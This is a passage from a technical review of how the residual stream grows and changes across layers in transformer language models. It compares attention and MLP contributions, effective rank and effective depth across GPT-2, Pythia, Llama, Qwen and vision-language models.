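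The longer outputs in GPT-2 XL have two possible explanations. The simpler one is that the weights of later layers turn any normalised input into a longer output. The other is that the stream changes in a way that normalisation does not remove, for example by accumulating features. Suppose each hidden unit in an MLP reads one entry of its input and switches on when that entry exceeds 1. The vectors (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) both have length 2, but the first activates one unit and the second activates two. If the units write vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, two active units produce an output 41% longer than one does. Layers with identical weights could therefore produce longer outputs as features accumulate, though only until every unit is active.

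One can test this by giving every layer the same kind of random input. If later layers still produce longer outputs, their weights must be at least part of the cause. If they don't, the weights could still contribute, because random vectors may lack properties of the real stream that affect output length.

For attention, the test uses the product of each head's value matrix and output matrix, which determines the head's output once its attention weights are fixed. The Frobenius norm of this product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the typical length of the output for a random input. In GPT-2 XL, this norm grows with depth at about the same rate as the real attention contributions, which supports the explanation based on the weights. However, the combined output of all 25 heads for a random input is about five times as long as the real contribution. One possible reason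 is that the real heads give much of their attention to the first token, whose output may be short.

For the MLPs, random inputs also produce outputs that grow at the observed rate, at least between layers 30 and 43, but the outputs are again too long. This is partly because random vectors activate about four times as many hidden units as real stream vectors do. The norms of the individual MLP matrices rise much more slowly than 4.5% per layer, but the share of active hidden units rises exponentially between about layers 5 and 20, for both random and real inputs. The weights can therefore produce longer outputs by activating more units, without being much larger. The two results cover different ranges of layers, so neither alone accounts for the growth from layer 5 to layer 41.

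Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) compares weights across the GPT-2 family. The matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while those that read from it stay roughly constant, in some cases after a drop in the first layers. The writing matrices grow much more in the small and medium models than in large and XL. This agrees with the modest growth of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 XL and may help explain why the stream grows faster in GPT-2 small.

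The learned scales γ of the normalisation, or gains, can also lengthen a sublayer's output, because they multiply its input. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined the gains of 16 pretrained models from nine families. In most of them, the MLP gains increase with depth. The attention gains show no clear trend. The MLP gains also show no clear trend in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B, and their increase is unclear in Phi-2.

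Srivastava and Kanan conclude that the stream's growth reflects a learned code for layer position, carried by the gains. The gains clearly correlate with depth in many models, but this correlation does not show how much of the growth they cause. To find out, one would have to change the gains and measure the stream again. The analysis of GPT-2 XL cannot separate the effect of the gains from that of the attention and MLP matrices either, because it folds the gains into those matrices before measuring them.

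### The role of weight decay

Weight decay penalises large weights, so it should discourage weights from growing exponentially across layers. A model can avoid this penalty by increasing the gains instead, which developers often exempt from weight decay. Even without an exemption, scaling an MLP's input through the gains requires far fewer large parameters. GPT-2 XL, with a width of 1,600, has 1,600 gains before each MLP and about 10 million weights in the MLP's first matrix. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* also describes the gains as the likely source of the growing outputs, because the weights are regularised.

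OPT and GPT-Neo were trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and Pythia with 0.01, but these families also differ in data, architecture and other training settings, so the early comparison could not isolate the effect of weight decay. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters that differed only in weight decay, which ranged from 0 to 3.0. The variance of the last layer's stream fell as the weight decay increased. At weight decays of 1.0 and 3.0, the variance was below 25, so a typical entry had a magnitude below 5.

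A weight decay of 0.1 shrank the stream and improved the model, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.63 without weight decay to 14.83. Stronger weight decay shrank the stream further but raised perplexity again, to 15.55 at a value of 1.0 and 773 at 3.0.

These runs do not show whether weight decay slows growth from layer to layer, because Muhtar and colleagues report the variance at the last layer, and weight decay could also shorten the embeddings and the outputs of early layers. If it halved the stream norm at every layer, the last-layer variance would fall by three quarters and the growth factor would stay the same.

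Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the average size of the final entries in a pre-norm model with D layers is at most proportional to (1 + C)ᴰ, where C depends on the weight decay. This bound allows exponential growth but doesn't show that it happens.

### A survey of 43 models

*The residual growth landscape*, a 2026 report posted on the open repository Zenodo, compares 43 models from 15 architecture families, with 70 million to 4 billion parameters. It measures growth as the stream norm at the last layer divided by the norm at the first. This ratio ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so its stream would grow by about 34% per layer if the growth were spread evenly over the 27 steps from first to last.

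Growth from layer to layer has almost no correlation with parameter count (rank correlation 0.043). If the 43 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.34. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result makes a strong relationship across families unlikely, but there could still be one within a family.

Other properties do change the size of the stream. When Muhtar and colleagues increased the number of layers from 12 to 32 and kept the width fixed, the last-layer variance rose. They also trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many small MLPs. These had about one sixth and one third of the variance of ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, so their stream norms were smaller by factors of about 2.4 and 1.7. Such differences are far too small to explain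 a 500-fold range of growth factors. OLMo-2 has the lowest growth factor, which fits its design, since it normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

One of the survey's two interventions rescales nine models analytically so that each model's stream grows uniformly. This worsened perplexity in eight of them and raised it by 2,073% in Qwen3-0.6B. The survey concludes that uneven growth is a learned feature, not a defect.

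Forcing equal growth in a trained model changes how much each layer counts relative to the others, unlike rescaling the whole stream by one number. The trained weights fit the original proportions, so a sudden change can do damage even if a model trained with uniform growth would work well. Training from scratch is a better test of whether growth itself is useful or harmful. Srivastava and Kanan trained a modified model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Its stream ended with four times the variance of a standard pre-norm model's, or twice the norm, and it predicted text better. Its layers also scale their inputs and outputs differently, so the larger stream may not explain the improvement.

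The other intervention removes more and more layers. A model's growth factor had almost no correlation with how well it withstood this (r = −0.09). Falcon-H1, with a growth factor of 9, was the most fragile, while GPT-2 XL, with a factor of 510, deteriorated gradually. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.57, so the test could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. Falcon-H1 also combines attention with another mechanism for moving information between tokens, which may matter more for its fragility than the growth of its stream.

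### Why published growth factors disagree

The survey's value of 510 for GPT-2 XL is about 100 times the growth measured between layers 5 and 41. The narrower range leaves out the first layers, where growth is especially fast, and the last few. The two measurements may also differ in the text used and the exact point of measurement. The survey itself uses different setups for its main comparison and its interventions, and according to its description, absolute values should not be compared between files. So the 510 for GPT-2 XL may not be on the same scale as the 2,747 for Qwen3-1.7B.

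A small norm at the first layer can inflate the growth factor. Suppose the layers of two models each add a vector of length 100 at right angles to the starting vector. If the starting vector has length 10, the stream grows by a factor of about 10. If it has length 1, the stream grows by a factor of about 100, although the layers added the same amount. The survey's description gives no first-layer norms, so it is unclear how much of the 500-fold range comes from differences in starting length.

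It is also unclear from the description whether the averages include position 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Gahtan and colleagues found a 310-fold peak at layer 2, the tokenizer adds a special start token automatically, so the average includes position 0 unless it is deliberately removed. Including it makes the average depend on the length of the text. If the first token has a stream norm of 310 and every other token has a norm of 1, the average is 4.1 in a text of 100 tokens and 32 in a text of ten. Including position 0 can also hide growth. If the other 99 streams in the longer text grow tenfold while the first stays at 310, the average rises only by a factor of 3.2, from 4.1 to 13.

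In GPT-2 XL, position 0 is unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the norm at this position rises sharply at layers 7 to 13 and falls back towards its original value in the final layers. This rise would strongly distort an average norm taken in the middle of the network, but would affect the ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's less.

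Models with similar total growth can also differ in growth per layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports total growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. The factors per layer are 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326 respectively, so the Qwen3 stream grows much faster per layer than the GPT-2 small stream. At 1.326 per layer, a stream reaches 4.4 times its starting length in just over five layers, while Qwen3-8B-Base has 36.

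For GPT-2 small, growth by a factor of 1.111 per layer would compound to 3.5 over twelve layers, not 4.3, so the two averages must involve different layers or methods. *Intrinsic Structure* also fits a linear model to the change between layers, with the logarithm of the stream norm among its variables. In all three cases, the fastest-growing component of this linear model has a growth factor within 3% of the measured growth per layer, which supports a constant growth factor as an approximation over the analysed layers.

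A model's stream can grow faster than those of other models and still be shorter. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the Llama stream grows by a factor of 8.8 over the five layers, more than twice the factor for GPT-J or Pythia, but at each of those layers the GPT-J and Pythia streams are 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as Llama's.

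## Do attention and MLP sublayers change the stream in different ways?

The stream's growth does not show which sublayer caused it. One sublayer can add longer vectors while the other does more to change how the tokens' vectors are arranged relative to one another. Most studies measure only one of these effects, and different studies use different models.

### How much attention adds to the stream

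An early measurement comes from masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, examined 32 variants of two such models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both are post-norm, so they normalise the stream after the addition:

x̃ᵢ = LayerNorm(xᵢ + Attention(xᵢ))

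Kobayashi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the result x̃ᵢ comes from other tokens. The attention output is already a sum with one term for each token it reads. Once the standard deviation σ(y) of the whole sum y is fixed, LayerNorm applies the same linear operation to every term yⱼ:

g(yⱼ) = ((yⱼ − mean(yⱼ)) / σ(y)) ⊙ γ

These transformed terms add up exactly to the output, apart from the constant shift β. Kobayashi and colleagues put the terms that attention brings in from other tokens into a context part. The preserved part contains the token's existing vector and whatever attention brings in from the token's own position. They then compute

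mixing ratio = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖preserved part‖)

The mixing ratio differs from attention's relative norm. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), and attention adds (1, 0) from the token itself and (0, 3) from other tokens. If we ignore normalisation, the mixing ratio is 3 / (3 + 11) = 0.21, while attention's relative norm is √(1² + 3²) / 10 = 0.32.

The table gives the average ratio under five methods, three of which leave out the stream's actual length.

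| What the method includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention output vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the stream assumed to count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention output vectors and the stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention output vectors, the stream and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

At a token with a mixing ratio of 18.8%, the context part is only 23% as long as the preserved part, so the vectors attention adds are much smaller than those already in the stream. But the ratio varies widely around its average. In BERT-base, it ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%, so the context part is sometimes longer than the preserved part.

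The weights are part of the reason. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices of all heads together shorten a random input to about 0.88 of its length. Attention also gives much of its weight to frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short. In BERT-tiny, the smallest model, these matrices lengthen a random input by a factor of 1.86, and the mixing ratio is 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

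These percentages may not apply to GPT-style models, which have to predict an unseen token at every position. BERT receives most of its input words unmasked and only has to reproduce them, which favours preserving the stream. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio is 19–30% for masked tokens, compared with 15–20% overall. Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs, so their study cannot show which sublayer adds more.

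### Attention early, MLPs late

Lad and colleagues compare the two sublayers in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families (Phi is Microsoft's series of small models). They plot the ratio ‖a‖ / ‖m‖ against relative depth. Attention's output is longer than the MLP's in the first few layers, and the ratio is lower in later layers. The MLP output's length grows with depth and peaks in the final layers of all 11 models. They show the shift as curves and describe its direction, but don't give a number summarizing its size.

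The shift appears in both sequential and parallel models, so it does not depend on the MLP receiving the attention output of its own layer. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, while Pythia and Phi run both on the same input. (Lad and colleagues list Phi as sequential, but *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on Phi-1, describes its layers as parallel.) GPT-2 XL's individual curves fit the pattern, with attention contributions falling below MLP contributions after about layer 30.

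Press, Smith and Levy had earlier found support for the same order by rearranging the sublayers of GPT-2-style models. According to Lad and colleagues' summary, the variants with more attention early and more MLPs late performed best. The measured shift may therefore reflect a useful division of work, rather than just the way output lengths happen to develop during training.

Lad and colleagues suggest what this division might be. Heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens, which would help a model combine pieces of words. MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular next tokens, called prediction neurons, become more common from about the middle of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. In the final layers, where the MLP output is longest, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them. Lad and colleagues identify both types by using each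 neuron's output weights to calculate how it would affect the logits.

The proportion of prediction and suppression neurons varies greatly between model families. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer can be prediction neurons and 25% can be suppression neurons, which is 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2. All three families still shift towards the MLP, so similar curves of ‖a‖ / ‖m‖ can come from quite different sets of neurons.

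GPT-2 departs from this pattern in its final layers, where the ratio rises again and attention regains some of its relative size. Lad and colleagues suspect that the cause is tied weights, since GPT-2 uses one matrix both to look up embeddings and to compute logits. They did not test this, and GPT-2 also differs from Pythia in that it was trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, and runs attention and the MLP in sequence rather than in parallel. Training two models that differ only in whether their weights are tied would show whether tied weights cause the rise.

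### A different balance in vision-language models

Vision-language models convert an image into a series of vectors and process them together with text tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured the sublayer contributions in three of these models, separately for text and image tokens. The table gives the results for text tokens.

| Model | Attention's share of the contributions | Where the MLP contributes most |
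|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 40–60% in most layers | layer 7 and the final layer |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | nearly 60–70% until late layers | late layers |
| PaliGemma2-10B | over 90% | early layers |

The percentages appear to be shares of the summed norms, ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖m‖), because Shanbhag and colleagues describe them as parts of the total change and measure absolute contributions by Euclidean length. If so, shares of 40–60% correspond to ‖a‖ / ‖m‖ ratios of roughly 0.67–1.5, shares of 60–70% to ratios of 1.5–2.3, and a share of 90% to a ratio of 9. BERT's 18.8% compares what attention brings from other tokens with the rest of the stream, not with the MLP, so it can't be placed on this scale.

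The late layers of PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B fit the pattern that Lad and colleagues reported. In PaliGemma-3B, the MLP contribution to text tokens has a length of about 100 at layer 7 and about 400 at the final layer. PaliGemma2-10B does not follow this pattern, because its MLP contributes most near the beginning and its attention contributions peak at layers 25 to 30.

PaliGemma2-10B is the largest of the three, but the difference may not come from its size. It also uses a different language model, Gemma 2, which normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. Attention's measured share therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher records the outputs before or after this normalisation. If attention produces a vector of length 50 and the MLP one of length 5, attention's share is 91% before normalisation. If normalisation then brings both vectors to the same length,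 attention's share of what enters the stream is 50%. Shanbhag and colleagues say they passed the tokens through each sublayer separately, but do not say whether they recorded the outputs before or after normalisation.

The balance also depends on the kind of token. At layer 7 of PaliGemma-3B, the stream changes sharply for text tokens but barely for image tokens. In PaliGemma2-10B, the MLP contributes more than attention to image tokens in the early layers, while attention contributes more to text tokens throughout. The study uses 100 to 200 image prompts for most measurements and doesn't compare them with ordinary text, so it is unclear whether the language models inside these systems would have the same balance on their own.

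### Similar inputs, different outputs

What a sublayer adds can also differ between layers. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) used CKA to measure how similar attention outputs, MLP inputs and MLP outputs each are from one layer of GPT-2 to the next. The attention outputs varied considerably and the MLP outputs also differed, but the MLP inputs hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues concluded that an MLP may not always need the attention output of its own layer. Similar inputs are weak evidence for this, however, because neighbouring states of the stream resemble each other whatever the sublayers add. A small difference in the input can also matter, for example by switching on many hidden units.

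Their next experiment tests the connection directly. They let every attention sublayer add its output to the stream as usual, but removed that output from the input of the MLP in the same layer:

normal MLP input: Norm(h + a)

changed MLP input: Norm(h)

This did far less damage than removing attention altogether, but it still made GPT-2 substantially worse at predicting text. The MLPs of a trained GPT-2 therefore use the latest attention output, even though their inputs are very similar.

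Models trained without this connection from the start seem to do almost as well. Kim and colleagues trained a parallel version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which reached a perplexity of 17.80, compared with 17.75 for the standard version. Its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 48.5 to 45.9, so perplexity alone may understate the cost. They also trained a version in which every later MLP receives the first layer's attention output a₁ in place of its own layer's:

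MLP input: Norm(h) + Norm(a₁)

This version reached a perplexity of 17.55. At 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 14.23, compared with 14.72 for standard GPT-2.

Kim and colleagues chose the first attention output because removing the first attention sublayer from GPT-2 raises perplexity far more than removing any later one. The gradient of the attention output, which indicates how strongly a small change to that output would affect the result, is also largest at the first layer. This may be partly because the stream is shorter in early layers, so a larger gradient alone does not show that the first attention sublayer carries more important information.

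A Llama-style model and a mixture-of-experts model that reused the first attention output also reached a lower training loss than their standard versions. The comparison of successive inputs and outputs described here, however, comes from GPT-2.

### Opposite effects on effective rank

Length and alignment describe one token at a time. To find out how the sublayers change the arrangement of all the tokens in a prompt, Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, calculates the covariance between token positions. With the streams of T tokens as the rows of a matrix H of width D, he subtracts the average row to get H̃ and computes

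C = H̃H̃ᵀ / D

The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_T of this matrix give the amount of variation along different directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives proportions pᵢ, and the effective rank is

erank(C) = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four directions each have a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Effective rank therefore counts directions, but gives little weight to those with little variation.

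Eliasof ran 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. In every model, the effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network, which he calls the bottleneck, and then rises again. The bottleneck can come early, for example at a relative depth of about 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B.

For Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, he also recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. He used three datasets, which cover everyday physical tasks, plausible continuations and school science. At the bottleneck, the average changes were:

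| Sublayer | Change in effective rank | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +5.4% | +1.3% to +10.6% |
| MLP | −6.6% | −12.9% to −1.7% |

Attention and the MLP changed the effective rank in opposite directions in all six combinations of model and dataset. If both average changes applied to the same prompt, they would nearly cancel and leave the effective rank 1.6% lower. Measuring only the whole layer would therefore miss most of each sublayer's effect. The intervals for the sizes of the two effects are wide and overlap, so the data do not show that the MLP has the larger effect.

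Eliasof also measures the ratio of the average covariance between different answer options to the average covariance within one option. Attention lowered this ratio by 4.0% (interval 0.7% to 7.9%), but the MLP raised it by 2.5% (0.7% to 4.7%).

Attention raises the effective rank even though it averages information across tokens. In a 2021 study that Kobayashi and colleagues cite, Dong and colleagues showed that a network made only of attention sublayers, without a residual stream, quickly collapses to a single direction. But with a residual stream, attention adds to what is already there. At the bottleneck, a few directions already dominate, so adding almost any other direction raises the effective rank. To lower it further, the MLP has to strengthen the dominant directions relative to the rest.

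In Pythia, the measured size of each sublayer's effect depends on the order in which the researcher adds the contributions. Attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the model never uses a state that includes attention's contribution but not the MLP's. Suppose two directions have variances of 9 and 1, attention raises the smaller to 4, and the MLP raises the larger to 100. Attention then increases the effective rank by 34% if it is added first, but by only 11% if it is added after the MLP. Qwen2.5-7B does not have this ambiguity because its MLP runs after attention.

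A position-0 spike could also affect the result. If 100 tokens have streams of length 1 at right angles to one another, the effective rank is 99, but lengthening one of those streams to 310 lowers it to about 1.01. An MLP that did this would seem to compress the entire prompt, even though it lengthened only one token's stream.

Eliasof repeated the search for the bottleneck after scaling all the centred vectors to the same length, and still found a minimum inside the network in 91% of cases. This does not rule out the spike as the cause, because he subtracted the average before scaling. In the example, subtracting the average gives every other token a component of 3.1 along the spike's direction, which is larger than the token's original length of 1. Calculating the covariance without position 0 would be a better test.

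### New directions without a higher effective rank

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, seem to find the reverse. They examined 15 vision-language models of three architectural types and concluded that attention mostly rearranges information within the directions the stream already uses, while MLPs add new directions.

The two findings can both be true, because a sublayer can add a new direction and still lower the effective rank. Suppose the stream has a variance of 1 along each of two directions, so its effective rank is 2. If an MLP adds a third direction with a variance of 20, the effective rank falls to 1.44, because most of the variance is now along the new direction.

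The two studies also define effective rank differently. Xi and colleagues calculate the proportions from the singular values of the stream matrix. Eliasof uses the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred matrix. Squaring gives more weight to the largest value. For a centred matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first definition gives an effective rank of 2.2 and the second gives 1.2. Testing whether the sublayers really behave differently in language models and vision-language models would require applying the same definition to both.

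Xi and colleagues also replaced learned attention weights with fixed values or random noise. On most of their datasets, the models did as well or better. This fits their view that attention contributes little new information in these models, at least for the tasks they tested. The result does not show that attention adds short vectors, because attention with random weights can still add long ones.

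### What holds across model families

The shift towards MLPs in later layers has the broadest support. It appears in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, and the MLP's contribution also rises late in PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B, though not in PaliGemma2-10B. Attention's decline is not always smooth, as its contributions drop around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. The overall balance between the sublayers is less predictable. Neither consistently adds the longer vector, and attention's share for text tokens ranges from about half to more than 90% in the three vision-language models alone.

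Kobayashi and colleagues found low mixing ratios across many sizes and training runs of BERT and RoBERTa, but these models are closely related and share a training task that favours preserving the input. The evidence that attention and MLP sublayers have opposite effects on effective rank comes from two models, measured at one point in the network on multiple-choice prompts. Xi and colleagues covered more models, but their distinction between rearranging existing directions and adding new ones is a different claim, so their work is not a replication.

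## Do later layers change the stream less in every model?

In most of the models that researchers have measured, later layers change the stream less, except for the last few. The decline is seldom as smooth as in the square-root reference case, and in at least one model, Qwen 3 32B, the early layers change the stream less than the later ones. "Less" can mean that a model's late layers change the stream less than its own early layers, or that a layer of a deep model changes it less than a layer of a shallow one.

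### The drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran 10 random GSM8K problems through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and averaged the relative norm and alignment of each sublayer and each whole layer. The relative norms stay fairly steady through the first half, drop sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers.

The alignment changes at the same place. The first layer writes almost at right angles to the stream, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that it mainly brings in context from nearby tokens. The alignment is then mostly positive for a while, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle, where they think the model stops erasing features and starts strengthening the ones it has.

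They connect this change to the model's prediction using the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate stream vector, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In Llama 3.1 70B, this early prediction starts to approach the final one around the same layer. The two probability distributions start to differ less, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and their five most likely tokens start to match. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the next-token probabilities. Positive alignment fits this conclusion, because a layer that further raises the highest token scores lengthens components already in the stream.

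The stream also grows faster when the alignment turns positive. A layer with a relative norm of 0.2 shortens the stream by about 4% if its alignment is −0.3, but lengthens it by about 8% if its alignment is +0.3. Contributions of constant length therefore shrink faster relative to the stream once the alignment is positive. But this effect is gradual, so it can't explain a sharp drop.

### Other Llama, Qwen and smaller models

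Csordás and colleagues repeated the measurements with two more Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen 3 models. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues measured the same two quantities for whole layers in 29 pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts are short family stories, and the model has to name the relationship between two of the people.

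| Models | Relative norm of later layers | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | drops sharply near the middle, rises in the last few layers | turns from negative to positive near the middle |
| Qwen 3 8B | steadier than in Llama | similar to Llama |
| Qwen 3 14B | steadier still | similar to Llama |
| Qwen 3 32B | higher than that of early layers | similar to Llama |
| Most of the 29 smaller models | declines | near zero in the middle layers, then increasingly positive |

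The Llama pattern holds from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but it is weaker in Qwen 3. In the 32B Qwen 3 model, alignment turns positive as in the other models, but later layers contribute more than early ones. A model can therefore switch from erasing to strengthening without its contributions getting smaller. Csordás and colleagues describe this model as different from all the others they examined, and they warn that their findings might not hold outside the Llama and Qwen families.

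Curth and colleagues also find the general trend in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi. The main exception is Phi-1, where the alignment seems to follow the opposite trend. They leave the first quarter of the layers and the last layer out of their plots because the contributions there are large enough to hide smaller differences elsewhere. Their results therefore describe a decline through the middle and later layers, excluding the last.

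Both studies use narrow prompts, with school math problems in one and stories built from a template in the other. The trends are similar, so the decline is less likely to be specific to math, but neither kind of prompt resembles the mixed text these models were trained on.

### Does the change come at a fixed relative depth?

Some researchers reduce such curves to one number, the effective depth, which is the layer at which a chosen measure indicates a shift from building up the stream to refining the prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, calculated it for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they compared a base model, an instruct model trained further to follow instructions, and a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model trained on a larger model's outputs to write out long chains of reasoning.

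They used three criteria:

- **Alignment:** the layer where the alignment, averaged over attention, the MLP and the whole layer, turns from negative to positive.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half of its maximum.
- **Top-five overlap:** the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens of the two predictions first exceeds 0.3.

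They then divided the result by the number of layers. The table gives the range of these ratios at each model size, across the three versions of the model and three datasets. The datasets are HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; GSM8K; and AIME24, a set of competition problems for high-school students.

| Size | Layers | Alignment | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
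|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.75–0.89, and one value of 0.07 | 0.86–0.89 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61–0.75, and one value of 0.43 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.94–0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio is stable across model sizes, and that larger models therefore have more layers that don't help compose features. But the ratio depends heavily on the criterion. For the 32B base model on HellaSwag, the three criteria give 0.69, 0.95 and 0.97. An effective depth of "70%" or "95%" means little unless the author names the criterion.

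The two logit-lens criteria also give later layers than one would expect from the change in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. This is partly because Csordás and colleagues looked for the point where the early prediction starts to approach the final one, whereas Hu and colleagues looked for the point where it has already moved a certain distance toward it.

Even under the alignment criterion, the ratio is only roughly constant. The nine values at each size average 0.64, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70, from the smallest model to the largest. The 32B model has 16 more layers than the 14B model, and its sign change comes about 15 layers later on average, whereas a fixed ratio of 0.63 would put it only 10 layers later. The four sizes also provide only three different depths, since the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

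The overlap results fit a fixed number of remaining layers better than a fixed ratio of depth. After the overlap passes 0.3, an average of 3.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 3.2 layers remain at the four model sizes. If the ratio were constant, the 64-layer models would have more than twice as many layers left as the 28-layer ones. Hu and colleagues note that the logit-lens ratios increase mildly with size.

The outliers show that the criteria can be fragile. The 1.5B distilled model has a KL ratio of 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two datasets. The threshold depends on the maximum divergence, so a high peak in one early layer could double the threshold and move the result by many layers. The alignment criterion is similarly sensitive, since a small change can move the crossing point when the average is close to zero. For the 7B base model, the crossing is at layer 11 on GSM8K and layer 16 on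 the other datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly the logit-lens ones, are somewhat unstable.

None of the three criteria includes the size of the contributions. In Qwen 3 32B, the alignment follows the usual pattern even though the later layers contribute more. A sign change at 70% of the depth therefore does not show that the last 30% of layers contribute little.

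### Reasoning models and harder problems

If reasoning models did more computation for each token, their effective depth might be higher. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this. Under the alignment criterion, the average ratio is 0.64 for the distilled models, 0.63 for the base models and 0.68 for the instruct models. The slightly higher value for the instruct models may not come from instruction training, because at 1.5B and 7B the base models are specialised for math, while the instruct models belong to the general Qwen2.5 line.

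The average alignment ratio also differs little between datasets, at 0.62 for HellaSwag and 0.66 for each math set. In all three 14B models, however, the sign change comes three to five layers later on the math problems than on HellaSwag. Difficulty could explain this, but HellaSwag also differs from the math sets in subject and wording.

Curth and colleagues separated difficulty from wording more carefully by varying only how many family relationships the model has to combine, from two to ten. In the pretrained models, this had a small and inconsistent effect on relative norm and alignment. After they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the contributions at almost all sizes were markedly less aligned with the stream for longer chains of relationships. Further training can therefore make the alignment depend on difficulty, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

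### Smaller turns in deeper models

Liu and colleagues compare models of different depths using the angle between successive states of the stream. In the Pythia models, the first and last layers turn the stream strongly, by close to 90 degrees in Pythia-410m, though the final normalisation may account for part of the last layer's turn. The layers in between turn it much less, and by similar angles from one layer to the next.

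Across the Pythia models, the average turn of the stream in a middle layer is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it is about half as large in a model with twice as many layers. The first and last layers, however, turn the stream by similar amounts in deep and shallow models. Qwen2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer does not turn the stream strongly on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that OPT spreads what the last layer does in other models over several layers.

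Each middle layer of a deep Pythia model changes the stream less than one in a shallow Pythia model, but the middle layers within one model are fairly even, which differs from the drop in Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues describe most tokens in Pythia-410m with an even path that turns 26 degrees at each of the 22 middle layers. They also report that the stream norm changes little there. To turn the stream by 26 degrees without changing its length, a layer needs a relative norm of 0.45 and an alignment of −0.22, so it must cancel part of the existing stream.

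Curth and colleagues, by contrast, found that later contributions shrink in Pythia too. The two results may be compatible if the decline is modest, because small differences between the middle layers are hard to see on a plot that also includes turns of nearly 90 degrees.

### Three accounts of depth

Liu and colleagues test three accounts of what a model gains from more layers. In the first, which they call compositional assembly, early layers handle simple features and later layers combine them into more abstract ones. A deeper model would share its early steps with a shallower model and then add new ones. Simple inputs should need fewer layers, so their streams should stop changing early.

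In procedural assembly, each layer refines the stream by moving it one step along a smooth path. A deeper model takes smaller steps and follows the path more accurately. Neighbouring layers should then make similar contributions, because the direction of a smooth path changes little between nearby points.

In the third account, ensemble averaging, many layers compute roughly the same transformation, each with its own error. Adding their contributions averages out part of the error, as averaging repeated measurements does. In a deeper model, each layer contributes a smaller share of the result, but the contributions of neighbouring layers need not point in the same direction.

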